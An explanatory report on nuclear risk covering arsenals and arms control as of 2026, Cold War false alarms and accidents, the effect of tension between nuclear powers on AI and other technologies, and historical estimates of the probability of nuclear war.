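# Nuclear risk, and how far tension between nuclear powers adds to the dangers of advanced technology

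## What nuclear risk is, and why rivalry may matter for other technologies

Nuclear risk combines the chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon, in war or by mistake, with the harm that would follow. Nine states have such weapons. The only wartime use came in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A weapon could go off for quite different reasons, and a precaution against one kind of detonation can make another more likely.

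Deliberate use is a strike that a leader orders with a correct understanding of the situation. The bombing of Hiroshima is one example. Another would be a strike by a state that was losing a conventional war and hoped that one small nuclear weapon would make its enemy stop.

Inadvertent use is a strike that a leader orders by mistake. The leader may believe a false alarm like the one in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported American missiles. An attacker in a conventional war may also cross the other side's threshold for nuclear use without realizing it. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. If Pakistan's commanders had thought the raids were the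 start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear weapons, they would have had a reason to use them before losing them. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation.

Accidental or unauthorised use is a detonation or launch that no lawful authority ordered, such as a bomb exploding when the aircraft carrying it crashes, or a crew firing without orders. No accident has yet produced a nuclear explosion.

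Writers define these terms differently. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses "inadvertent" only for cases where a state acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing an adversary's red line. The wider sense, which also covers false alarms, seems more useful, because in both cases a leader means to act but is wrong about the facts. Horowitz and his co-authors know of no war that began by accident, though accidents have raised tension between countries many times.

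### Deterrence and the minutes after a warning

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker could not accept. The threat works only if the victim could still retaliate after being hit, an ability called second-strike capability. When both sides have this capability and know that the other has it, they are in a state of mutually assured destruction. The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom Horowitz and colleagues quote, held that the balance is stable only when neither side's first strike could destroy the other's ability to strike back. Horowitz and colleagues argue that mutually assured destruction led Washington and Moscow to rely less on pre-emptive attack in their war plans.

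The threat of retaliation is meant to deter deliberate attacks, but it does not restrain a leader who thinks an attack has already begun. Some ways of making retaliation certain also increase the risk of a mistake. Submarines add less to this risk because they are hidden at sea, so their captains can wait before firing. Missile silos are in fixed locations that the enemy knows. To avoid losing the missiles in them, a state can adopt launch on warning, which means firing them after its sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads land.

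Leaders have little time to decide how to respond to a missile attack. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast takes less. Satellites detect the heat of the launch first, and ground radars pick up the warheads later. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) explains that Russia and the United States rely on both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone authorises a reply. China seems to be building a similar system. The US Defense Department estimates that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Officers must then judge the alarm, find the leader and brief him, and any order needs time to reach the crews. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast discussion with two former US arms control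 officials, the host says presidents have "five minutes to decide". This is a rough, unofficial figure, but these timings make it plausible.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. A government's fear of a surprise attack partly determines how many missiles it keeps on high alert and how readily it would fire them in response to a warning.

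### Arsenals, treaties and tests in late 2026

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 include three warhead counts. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The usable stockpile also includes warheads in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
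| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The usable stockpile rose by about 130 warheads in a year. About 90 of these are Russian, and Kristensen and Korda attribute that increase largely to a new assessment of weapons that Russia may have had all along. The rest comes from growth in the stockpiles of China, India and North Korea.

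China's growth matters most. Its arsenal grew from about 200 warheads around 2020 to about 600 by the start of 2025, and to about 620 over that year. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and American officials say it has loaded over 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Even if China had 1,000 warheads in 2030, which SIPRI considers possible, its stockpile would be about a quarter the size of Russia's or the United States' today. Both the growth of China's arsenal and its smaller size feature in the dispute over what should replace New START.

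New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. (The table's figures are higher partly because they include weapons at bomber bases and short-range bombs in Europe, which the treaty counted differently or left out.) The treaty had been failing for some time, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts. Inspections stopped in 2020 with the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the caps.

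Putin then offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, and Donald Trump turned him down. The United States says a new agreement must include China, and China answers that its arsenal is far smaller. Each side has a point, and a compromise is hard to draw up because equal ceilings would allow China's arsenal to grow several times over, while a freeze at present levels would hold it to about a sixth of the American stockpile.

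Since then there have been meetings but no negotiations. In February, Washington and Moscow reopened a high-level military channel that had been shut since 2021. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated an earlier statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The association campaigns for disarmament, so its disappointment is to be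 expected, but the comparison with the 2010 dialogue is fair.

Russia and the United States still carry out a range of risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, and both run centres that pass urgent messages around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that China has far fewer such arrangements with Moscow and barely any with Washington. The United States and China, whose nuclear balance is changing fastest, therefore have the least practice in explaining their actions to each other.

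Whether nuclear testing will resume is also unsettled. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, but the 1996 treaty that would ban all test explosions has never entered into force. On 30 October 2025 Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. In February 2026 a US official accused China of a secret explosion on 22 June 2020, which American officials put at about ten tons of TNT, a tiny yield for a nuclear weapon. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) reports that data from the international monitoring network do not conclusively show the event was nuclear, and that China denies the accusation. It also cites an internal planning document in which the US agency that maintains the warheads aims to carry out Trump's directive before the end of 2028. Russia has said it would respond to any test with measures of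 its own.

Nobody outside China can settle what happened in June 2020, because the test ban treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. American scientists have worked on better detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a nuclear test in an underground cavity, which muffles the shock. The unproved suspicion about June 2020 has already contributed to a presidential directive, a fair example of how mistrust works between nuclear powers.

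The best-known summary of these dangers is the Doomsday Clock, which stands at 85 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announced the setting on 27 January in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). It is four seconds closer than the year before and the closest ever. The setting is a board of experts' combined judgement about nuclear weapons, climate change, AI and other threats rather than a measurement, and it can't be converted into a probability. The board chose it before New START expired.

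### Tension, and the paths to other technologies

Tension is the shared belief of rival states that war between them may be near. Extreme tension doesn't always lead to war, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed, and a surprise attack can start a war that one side hardly feared. But tension can make war more likely by changing how a government interprets an ambiguous event. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi warned at the Shenzhen meeting that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict.

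Tension also differs from competition, though much writing on the subject treats them as the same. In late 2026 the three leaders speak warmly of one another while all three countries are modernising their arsenals. If competition alone makes states careless with new technology, a friendly summit will do little for safety, but if the fear of war makes them careless, calming that fear could help a great deal.

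Tension between nuclear powers may also matter for other technologies, mainly AI. The leading AI developers are private companies, several of them in rival countries, and some technologists warned in July 2026 that they were close to automating AI research, with results that people might not be able to understand or control. Hostility between those countries could add to such dangers in three ways.

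Rivalry could lead to war between great powers. Such a war might become nuclear, and even if it did not, it would put governments under pressure to field systems before fully testing them. For these reasons, some writers treat great power war as a risk factor for other catastrophes.

Rivalry between nuclear powers could also speed up the development of dangerous technologies. Horowitz and colleagues give the clearest mechanism. Automated systems are brittle, and the more a state doubts that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more willing it would be to use them in its nuclear forces anyway. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes the looser claim that the desire for nuclear superiority spills over into military AI and space.

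Analysts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command and control, the sensors, networks and rules a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries "are racing" to bring AI into these systems. Kristensen and Korda agree that AI now contributes to many of them, but report a general assumption that it does supporting jobs, such as predicting maintenance needs and training crews, and is kept out of launch decisions. Outsiders cannot check because of secrecy, so Kimball's claim of a race is plausible but unproven.

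Finally, tension could block cooperation on safety. Kimball complains that the nuclear powers broadly accept that a human must make any decision to launch, but have never held sustained talks on what this requires in practice. Yet in 2024, when relations were poor, Joe Biden and Xi issued matching statements that humans should keep control of nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control in Biden's White House, tells ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement", only a sign that both countries share the same intent. At Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were a good thing. Hostile powers can evidently make similar statements, but it is less clear whether they could agree to inspections or binding limits.

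Technology can also increase tension between nuclear powers. If AI helped one state find another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state would fear losing its ability to retaliate. It might fear this even if the system worked badly, since it could not be sure how well it worked. Horowitz and colleagues add that a state facing a rival with much better automated conventional forces may rely more on its nuclear weapons. Missile defence can have the same effect without AI. According to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), a Bulgarian site's relay of the agency's reporting, Putin made his offer on New START conditional on Washington not building up its missile defences. To Moscow, defences that could stop the few Russian missiles left after a first strike look like preparation for such a strike.

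Hostility between states can lead them to build weapons, and those weapons can increase the hostility. China adds missile silos, for example, and advocates in Washington cite them as a reason to put more warheads on American missiles. So the fact that hostile states build dangerous weapons is very weak evidence about which caused which.

This is one reason why no single kind of evidence settles how much tension matters. Another is that nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, and eighty years without one is consistent with either a tiny yearly chance or an alarming one. Close calls are more numerous, but governments keep many of the files secret, and historians disagree about how close the known cases came to war. Forecasters can estimate the probability, but nobody can yet check their accuracy on a catastrophe that has not occurred. Unlike historians, experimenters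 can vary the level of hostility while holding everything else fixed, but they study volunteers or computer models, not a president with five minutes to decide. Mathematical models of a race give exact conclusions about rivals who behave as the models assume, but Washington and Beijing may not behave that way.

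## False alarms, accidents and crises since 1945

No state has fired a nuclear weapon by mistake, so the evidence about such mistakes comes from cases that stopped short of that. Historians can reconstruct several of these almost minute by minute, mostly from American files. The cases happened at very different levels of tension, so comparing them is useful for judging how much tension adds to the risk.

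### False alarms in quieter years

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon. The radar had been in service for four days and belonged to the first of three stations meant to spot Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. When the moon crossed the lower of the radar's two beams, the command post at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, received an alarm at level five, the highest at the time. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, the Air Force's official history of the radar network, nobody acted on the alarm because a computer should have followed it with predictions of where the missiles would land, and none came.

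Later accounts are more dramatic. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* reports nearly 1,000 missiles on the screens. Time magazine, describing a television re-creation, reports more than a hundred, with officers considering advising Washington to retaliate. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some sources describe calm checking and others panic. Ray's version deserves more weight because he worked from the command's own records, though as an official historian he had little reason to dwell on panic. The Air Force had asked for a system that would ignore meteors, but nobody had thought about the moon. Engineers soon kept the moon's echoes out of the computer, but then vehicles driving near the antennas set off alarms, and later satellites and their debris did too.

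The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked far more like a real attack. Software that simulated a Soviet missile raid to test NORAD's computers got into the live warning display. The raid appeared at the same time on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers from a research institute in Washington, reprints an account of the night by Robert Gates, a former White House aide. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski with a call reporting some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation.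 Odom rang again and said 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote Carter a much calmer report, which Odom forwarded through Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). According to Brown, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellite and radar data did not match the display, and an emergency conference ruled the attack false in under six minutes. He wrote that no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. Other accounts contradict him. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews headed for their planes, and Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that both forces were on full alert.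 Citing newly declassified papers, Kimball also dates Brzezinski's phone call to 3 June 1980, but he still blames it on the test software, which caused only the November alarm. Brown had a reason to reassure Carter, but he was writing in secret, within days, to a president who could check, so his version of the alert is probably the most reliable. How close Brzezinski came to calling Carter, and on which night, remains unclear.

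The alarm did some diplomatic damage. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a senior State Department adviser thought gratuitously insulting. Wright thinks low tension made officers sceptical from the start, while the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult. Both can be right, because relations were souring but nobody in Washington expected a war that week. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was still more than a month away.

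Brown had told Carter that new rules for the test computer made a repeat impossible. Seven months later there were three more false alarms within ten days, from a different cause. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain the fault in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly sent a dummy message to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random.

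At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at the US Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles on their way, and soon 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD, which was sending the data, had no display of it and so saw nothing wrong. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that the Pentagon's screen then showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly landed already. Officers could see that the numbers made no sense and that no sensor supported them. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. The fault came back three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

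Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been at all close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and done nothing irrevocable. That seems fair. They also asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if it had begun amid stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one.

Moscow and Washington were on good terms on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket. On Russian radar it looked like the start of an American attack, Kimball reports, and President Boris Yeltsin said that it led him to activate the briefcase through which he could authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alert ended when they saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists on Russian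 forces suspect that Yeltsin dramatised the episode when he described it to reporters soon afterwards. If his account was accurate, friendly relations did not prevent the nuclear command procedure from starting, though they probably made it easier to stop.

### How tension changes the meaning of an alarm

How seriously an officer should take an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000 and would detect 99% of real attacks. If p is the chance of an attack on a given day, the chance that an alarm is real is

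0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)).

In a calm year p, the chance of an attack on a given day, might be one in a million. A million such days would include, on average, one attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 0.1% chance of being real. In a bad crisis the officer might put p at one in a thousand. A million such days would include 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and 999 false alarms. An alarm would then have about a 50% chance of being real, even though the equipment is as accurate as before.

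These numbers are invented, and one in a thousand per day is very high. If it lasted, war would come within about three years on average. But the effect can occur even when nobody is planning an attack. The officer's p is a belief about the enemy, and if that belief is exaggerated on both sides, both will read too much into a glitch. Wright makes this argument without the arithmetic, warning that high tension with Russia or China could change how Americans interpret ambiguous data.

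Cross-checks can greatly reduce the risk from a false alarm. If ground radars as good as the first system should already be able to detect the warheads but show nothing, the 50% chance of a real attack falls to about 1%. The Americans had that kind of reassurance in 1979 and 1980. But a leader who plans to launch on warning may feel unable to wait for the radars.

### Close calls in tense months

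In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. Neither he nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted war, but several things went wrong during the crisis without either man's knowledge. After thirteen days Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

Some were false alarms, which stayed virtually unknown for many years, according to the National Security Archive. The political scientist Scott Sagan reconstructed several in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On 28 October a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Tampa, Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the report was false when the predicted time of impact passed without a detonation. Nobody reacted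 more strongly, perhaps because a nuclear war seemed unlikely to begin with a single missile.

The day before, American destroyers had cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the crew apparently never heard. They were out of contact with Moscow, in terrible heat and bad air, and the Americans didn't know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, helped to calm Savitsky, and the submarine surfaced.

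In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) suggests that Arkhipov may have stopped a Soviet nuclear attack single-handedly. The evidence for that is thin. Another Soviet submarine commander from the same operation doubted Orlov's story, and Arkhipov himself said the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain, Savitsky, took this for an attack. In every version, Savitsky misread American signals as the possible start of a war. Tension made this mistake much more likely, because in an ordinary month a submarine commander would have had little reason to think that a few small explosions meant war.

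The year 1983 was probably the most dangerous since Cuba. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, feared an American first strike against his country's leadership. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how President Reagan's "Evil Empire" speech and his plan for missile defences, both in March, seemed to confirm Andropov's distrust. On 1 September Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. On 26 September, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites falsely reported American missiles. The usual explanation is that the sensors registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

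The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. Kimball quotes his reason: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Petrov also knew that the satellites were prone to errors. In terms of the worked example, he only had to believe that a real attack would look different, even if he thought war was likely. High tension weakens this kind of reasoning less than it weakens trust in the enemy. But the reasoning would have failed against a false alarm showing 500 missiles, and the American display in 1979 had shown even more.

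Writers disagree about what Petrov did and how much it mattered. Kimball writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, while in other accounts he reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. Tegmark thinks a computer in his place would have followed protocol, and cites speculation that this might have led to war. But Petrov's superiors would still have had to order a launch, probably after looking for confirmation from ground radars, which would have detected no missiles. Petrov clearly made a mistaken launch less likely, but it is harder to argue that he was the last person who could have prevented one.

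In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, while Soviet intelligence was looking hard for signs of an attack. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Its documents also confirm that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared, "to varying degrees", a Western first strike under cover of the autumn's exercises. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, on photographs from 9 November that showed fully armed fighters on air defence alert in East Germany. Soviet aircraft had by then stopped flying for a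 week without explanation. Perroots had advised against raising the American alert in response, so the two sides did not keep adding precautions in reaction to each other.

American officials later disagreed about how serious the 1983 war scare had been. An intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board took the opposite view in 1990, and The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes its judgement that Washington may have put relations "on a hair trigger". Some historians, including Simon Miles, think the scare is largely a myth. The Soviet papers show that people near the top were afraid, but not that anyone was about to launch. A frightened defender would put fighters on air defence alert, as would an attacker.

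### The Goldsboro crash

Tension also affects how many nuclear weapons are exposed to accidents. In the early 1960s the Pentagon kept nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise Soviet attack could not catch them all on the ground (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs.

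One bomb came down by parachute and went through nearly all the steps of a real attack. In *The final switch*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) reconstructs the accident from an internal film and a 1987 review from Sandia, the laboratory that designs the bombs' arming and safety systems. The twisting of the aircraft pulled out a safety pin attached to a cord that ran to the cockpit. As the bomb fell, its power came on, and its pressure switches and timer ran as designed. When it hit the ground, it sent the signal to fire. One switch, still at "safe" because nobody in the cockpit had armed the bomb, prevented a nuclear explosion of about four megatons. The Sandia film mentions some thirty other incidents in which a switch of that type had operated by accident.

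The second bomb failed to detonate for different reasons, according to Sandia's February 1961 investigation, which is summarised in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The bomb's parachute did not open, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery needed for detonation. The impact turned the safety switch to "armed" but also broke its contacts.

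Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told colleagues in 1963 that the United States had avoided an explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". The physical evidence supports him, because the second bomb showed that a crash could turn the kind of switch that had kept the first from exploding. Engineers in the Sandia film admit that some people would still see the outcome as a success, since a safety device worked.

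A 1959 Sandia study warned that people might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for the start of an unannounced war. At a calm moment they would probably wait for an explanation, but during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a four-megaton explosion in North Carolina could have been very hard to explain in time. The airborne alert flights continued for seven years after the Goldsboro crash and ended only after another B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland in 1968.

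### Does deterrence make people careful?

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued from the early 1980s that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, because even a small chance of losing their cities deters them. He expected the same fear to make governments look after their weapons properly. Horowitz and colleagues cite an earlier version of the idea from the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who wrote in 1959 that the threat of mutual destruction gave both powers every reason to reduce the chance of accidental war. Horowitz and colleagues also say that nuclear states have spent vast resources on reducing the risk of unintended escalation.

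Sagan, who debated Waltz in print for years, answers that the weapons are operated by organisations, not leaders, and that organisations have routines, rivalries and reputations to protect. He drew on *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow studied the nuclear power industry and other hazardous technologies. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in a system whose parts both interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly connected that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions. The alarms of June 1980 fit this argument well, since the message that went wrong existed only to check that the lines were working.

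According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan thinks the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if serious political tension had made officers more nervous. The first possibility was plausible. Hart and Goldwater record that on 15 March 1980, between the November and June alarms, Soviet crews launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise and one appeared to threaten North America. Sagan also argues that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape rather than the faulty design of the system. Brown's assurance after the first alarm that it could not recur is good evidence for this.

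Some of the evidence goes against Sagan's view. After June 1980 NORAD gave the dummy message a different format, installed a display of what it was sending and added checks on its messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data before alerting the bombers. These were changes to the system's design. NORAD had also sent up fighters during the false alarm the previous November but did not do so in June, so somebody had learned from the earlier alarm.

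Waltz and Sagan disagree less than their long debate suggests. Waltz explains why no leader has chosen a nuclear war, and the behaviour of Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 supports him. Sagan explains why weapons and warning systems kept failing even under cautious leaders. They still disagree about whether leaders' fear makes those weapons and systems safer. That fear led governments to fund safety measures, but it also led to the bomber flights and the readiness to launch on warning, because the same leaders feared that an enemy might strike first.

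Tension between nuclear powers probably makes leaders more careful about starting a war and also puts more weapons on alert in the hands of people who expect one. Both effects were strong during the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders' caution was enough to prevent war, but one case is not enough to conclude that it usually will be.

### Luck, and what the record leaves out

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that some nuclear crises ended well for reasons that had little to do with how they were managed. He thinks scholars and officials give too much credit to control, and that people who treat these outcomes as proof of good management become overconfident about the next crisis. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 is an example, if Orlov's story is true, because the Soviet navy had not put him there to restrain a captain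 under attack.

Luck played a larger part in some cases than in others. It would be unfair to credit luck for the officers' success in June 1980, because they had independent sensors, knew how to read them and had rehearsed what to do. Chance mattered much more at Goldsboro, because nobody had designed the switch to survive the break-up of an aircraft. Petrov's case falls in between. He judged well, but another officer might have judged differently, and Soviet planners had not intended the decision to rest on one man's sense of how wars begin.

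Estimating a yearly probability of nuclear war from this record starts with counting false alarms, and the count depends on the definition. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had put no confidence in any of them. Hart and Goldwater found that in 1979 alone officers held 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, besides 1,544 routine ones. In the 18 months to June 1980, only four alarms reached the next level, at which senior officers join in, and none had ever reached the level that would bring in the president. These counts show that warning systems fail often and that people have caught the failures so far. They don't give a rate of war, because that also depends on how often people will fail to catch a false alarm, and under what tension, and the record contains no such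 failure.

The files are also deliberately incomplete. Brown promised Carter in June 1980 to be "brutally honest internally" while fixing the faults with as little publicity as possible. When a White House adviser proposed a study of accidental nuclear war that summer, Odom (1980) opposed it in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, partly because it might open debates about weaknesses in command that the administration could not win. The public learned of the false alarm of 28 May 1980 only in 2012. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) added new records about October 1979, when a radar on the Oregon coast misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine missile and Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

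The United States is the most open nuclear power, yet these records took decades to come out. Russia has released much less, and China almost nothing about its false alarms. Wright predicted in 2015 that China would discover bugs in its warning system, as the Americans and Soviets had, and that those bugs could be disastrous during a period of tension in Asia. The Chinese system is now coming into service, and nobody outside the Chinese military knows what false alarms it has produced.

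## Probabilities calculated from history and from chains of events

The simplest estimate of the probability of nuclear war counts only the years without one and ignores close calls. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a span of 81 years. The base rate, or past frequency, over that period is therefore zero, which is a poor forecast because it would mean that nuclear war could never happen.

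### What 81 quiet years can show

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gets round this by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without it. If an event happened in s out of n years, the rule puts its chance of happening next year at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no nuclear wars in 81 years (s = 0, n = 81), Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year. If that annual chance stayed constant, a nuclear war would be 70% likely within a century. The rule gives 55%, because it lowers the estimate after each further year without one.

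Laplace's rule assumes that, before anyone looked at the record, every yearly probability of nuclear war from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, so a 90% chance deserved as much belief as a 1% chance. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, puts more weight on very low and very high values and gives an estimate of about 0.6%. Laplace's rule would give an estimate that low only after another 81 years without nuclear war.

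The rule of three needs no starting assumption. If an event has not happened in n trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 81 years, that is 3/81, or 3.7% a year. The rule gives only an upper limit, because a record with no events is also consistent with a tiny risk.

| Yearly risk, if constant | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 50 years |
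|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3% | 8% | 78% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99% |

The record all but excludes an annual risk of 10% and makes 3% look doubtful, but it does little to distinguish between lower risks. It favours an annual risk of one in 10,000 over one in 100 by only a little more than two to one, so a person who already had strong reasons to believe either figure could keep believing it.

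In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) start from a rate of one nuclear war in 72 years, counting 1945, but explain why they would not trust it. The United States was the only nuclear power in 1945 and had no retaliation to fear, so Hiroshima is weak evidence of how a president would behave now. The risk also changes from year to year with relations between the nuclear powers, which a single average does not show.

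### Multiplying the steps to war

Engineers estimate the risk of rare disasters by breaking them into steps that have happened more often. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, whose historical rate of fatal crashes was zero until July 2000. Its tyres, however, had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal crash a tyre burst, the tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft came down. The frequency of the first two steps had been a reason to worry before the crash.

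A fault tree is a diagram of the possible routes to a disaster. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of things that must all go wrong, and adds the probabilities of routes that would each be enough alone. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, applied the method to nuclear war in 2008, considering only crises over Cuba. His *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a handout for his students, goes through the steps. He found three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have started such a crisis: the American missiles in Turkey that preceded the crisis of 1962, a threat by Ronald Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years is a rate of 6% a year, and one of the three led to a crisis.

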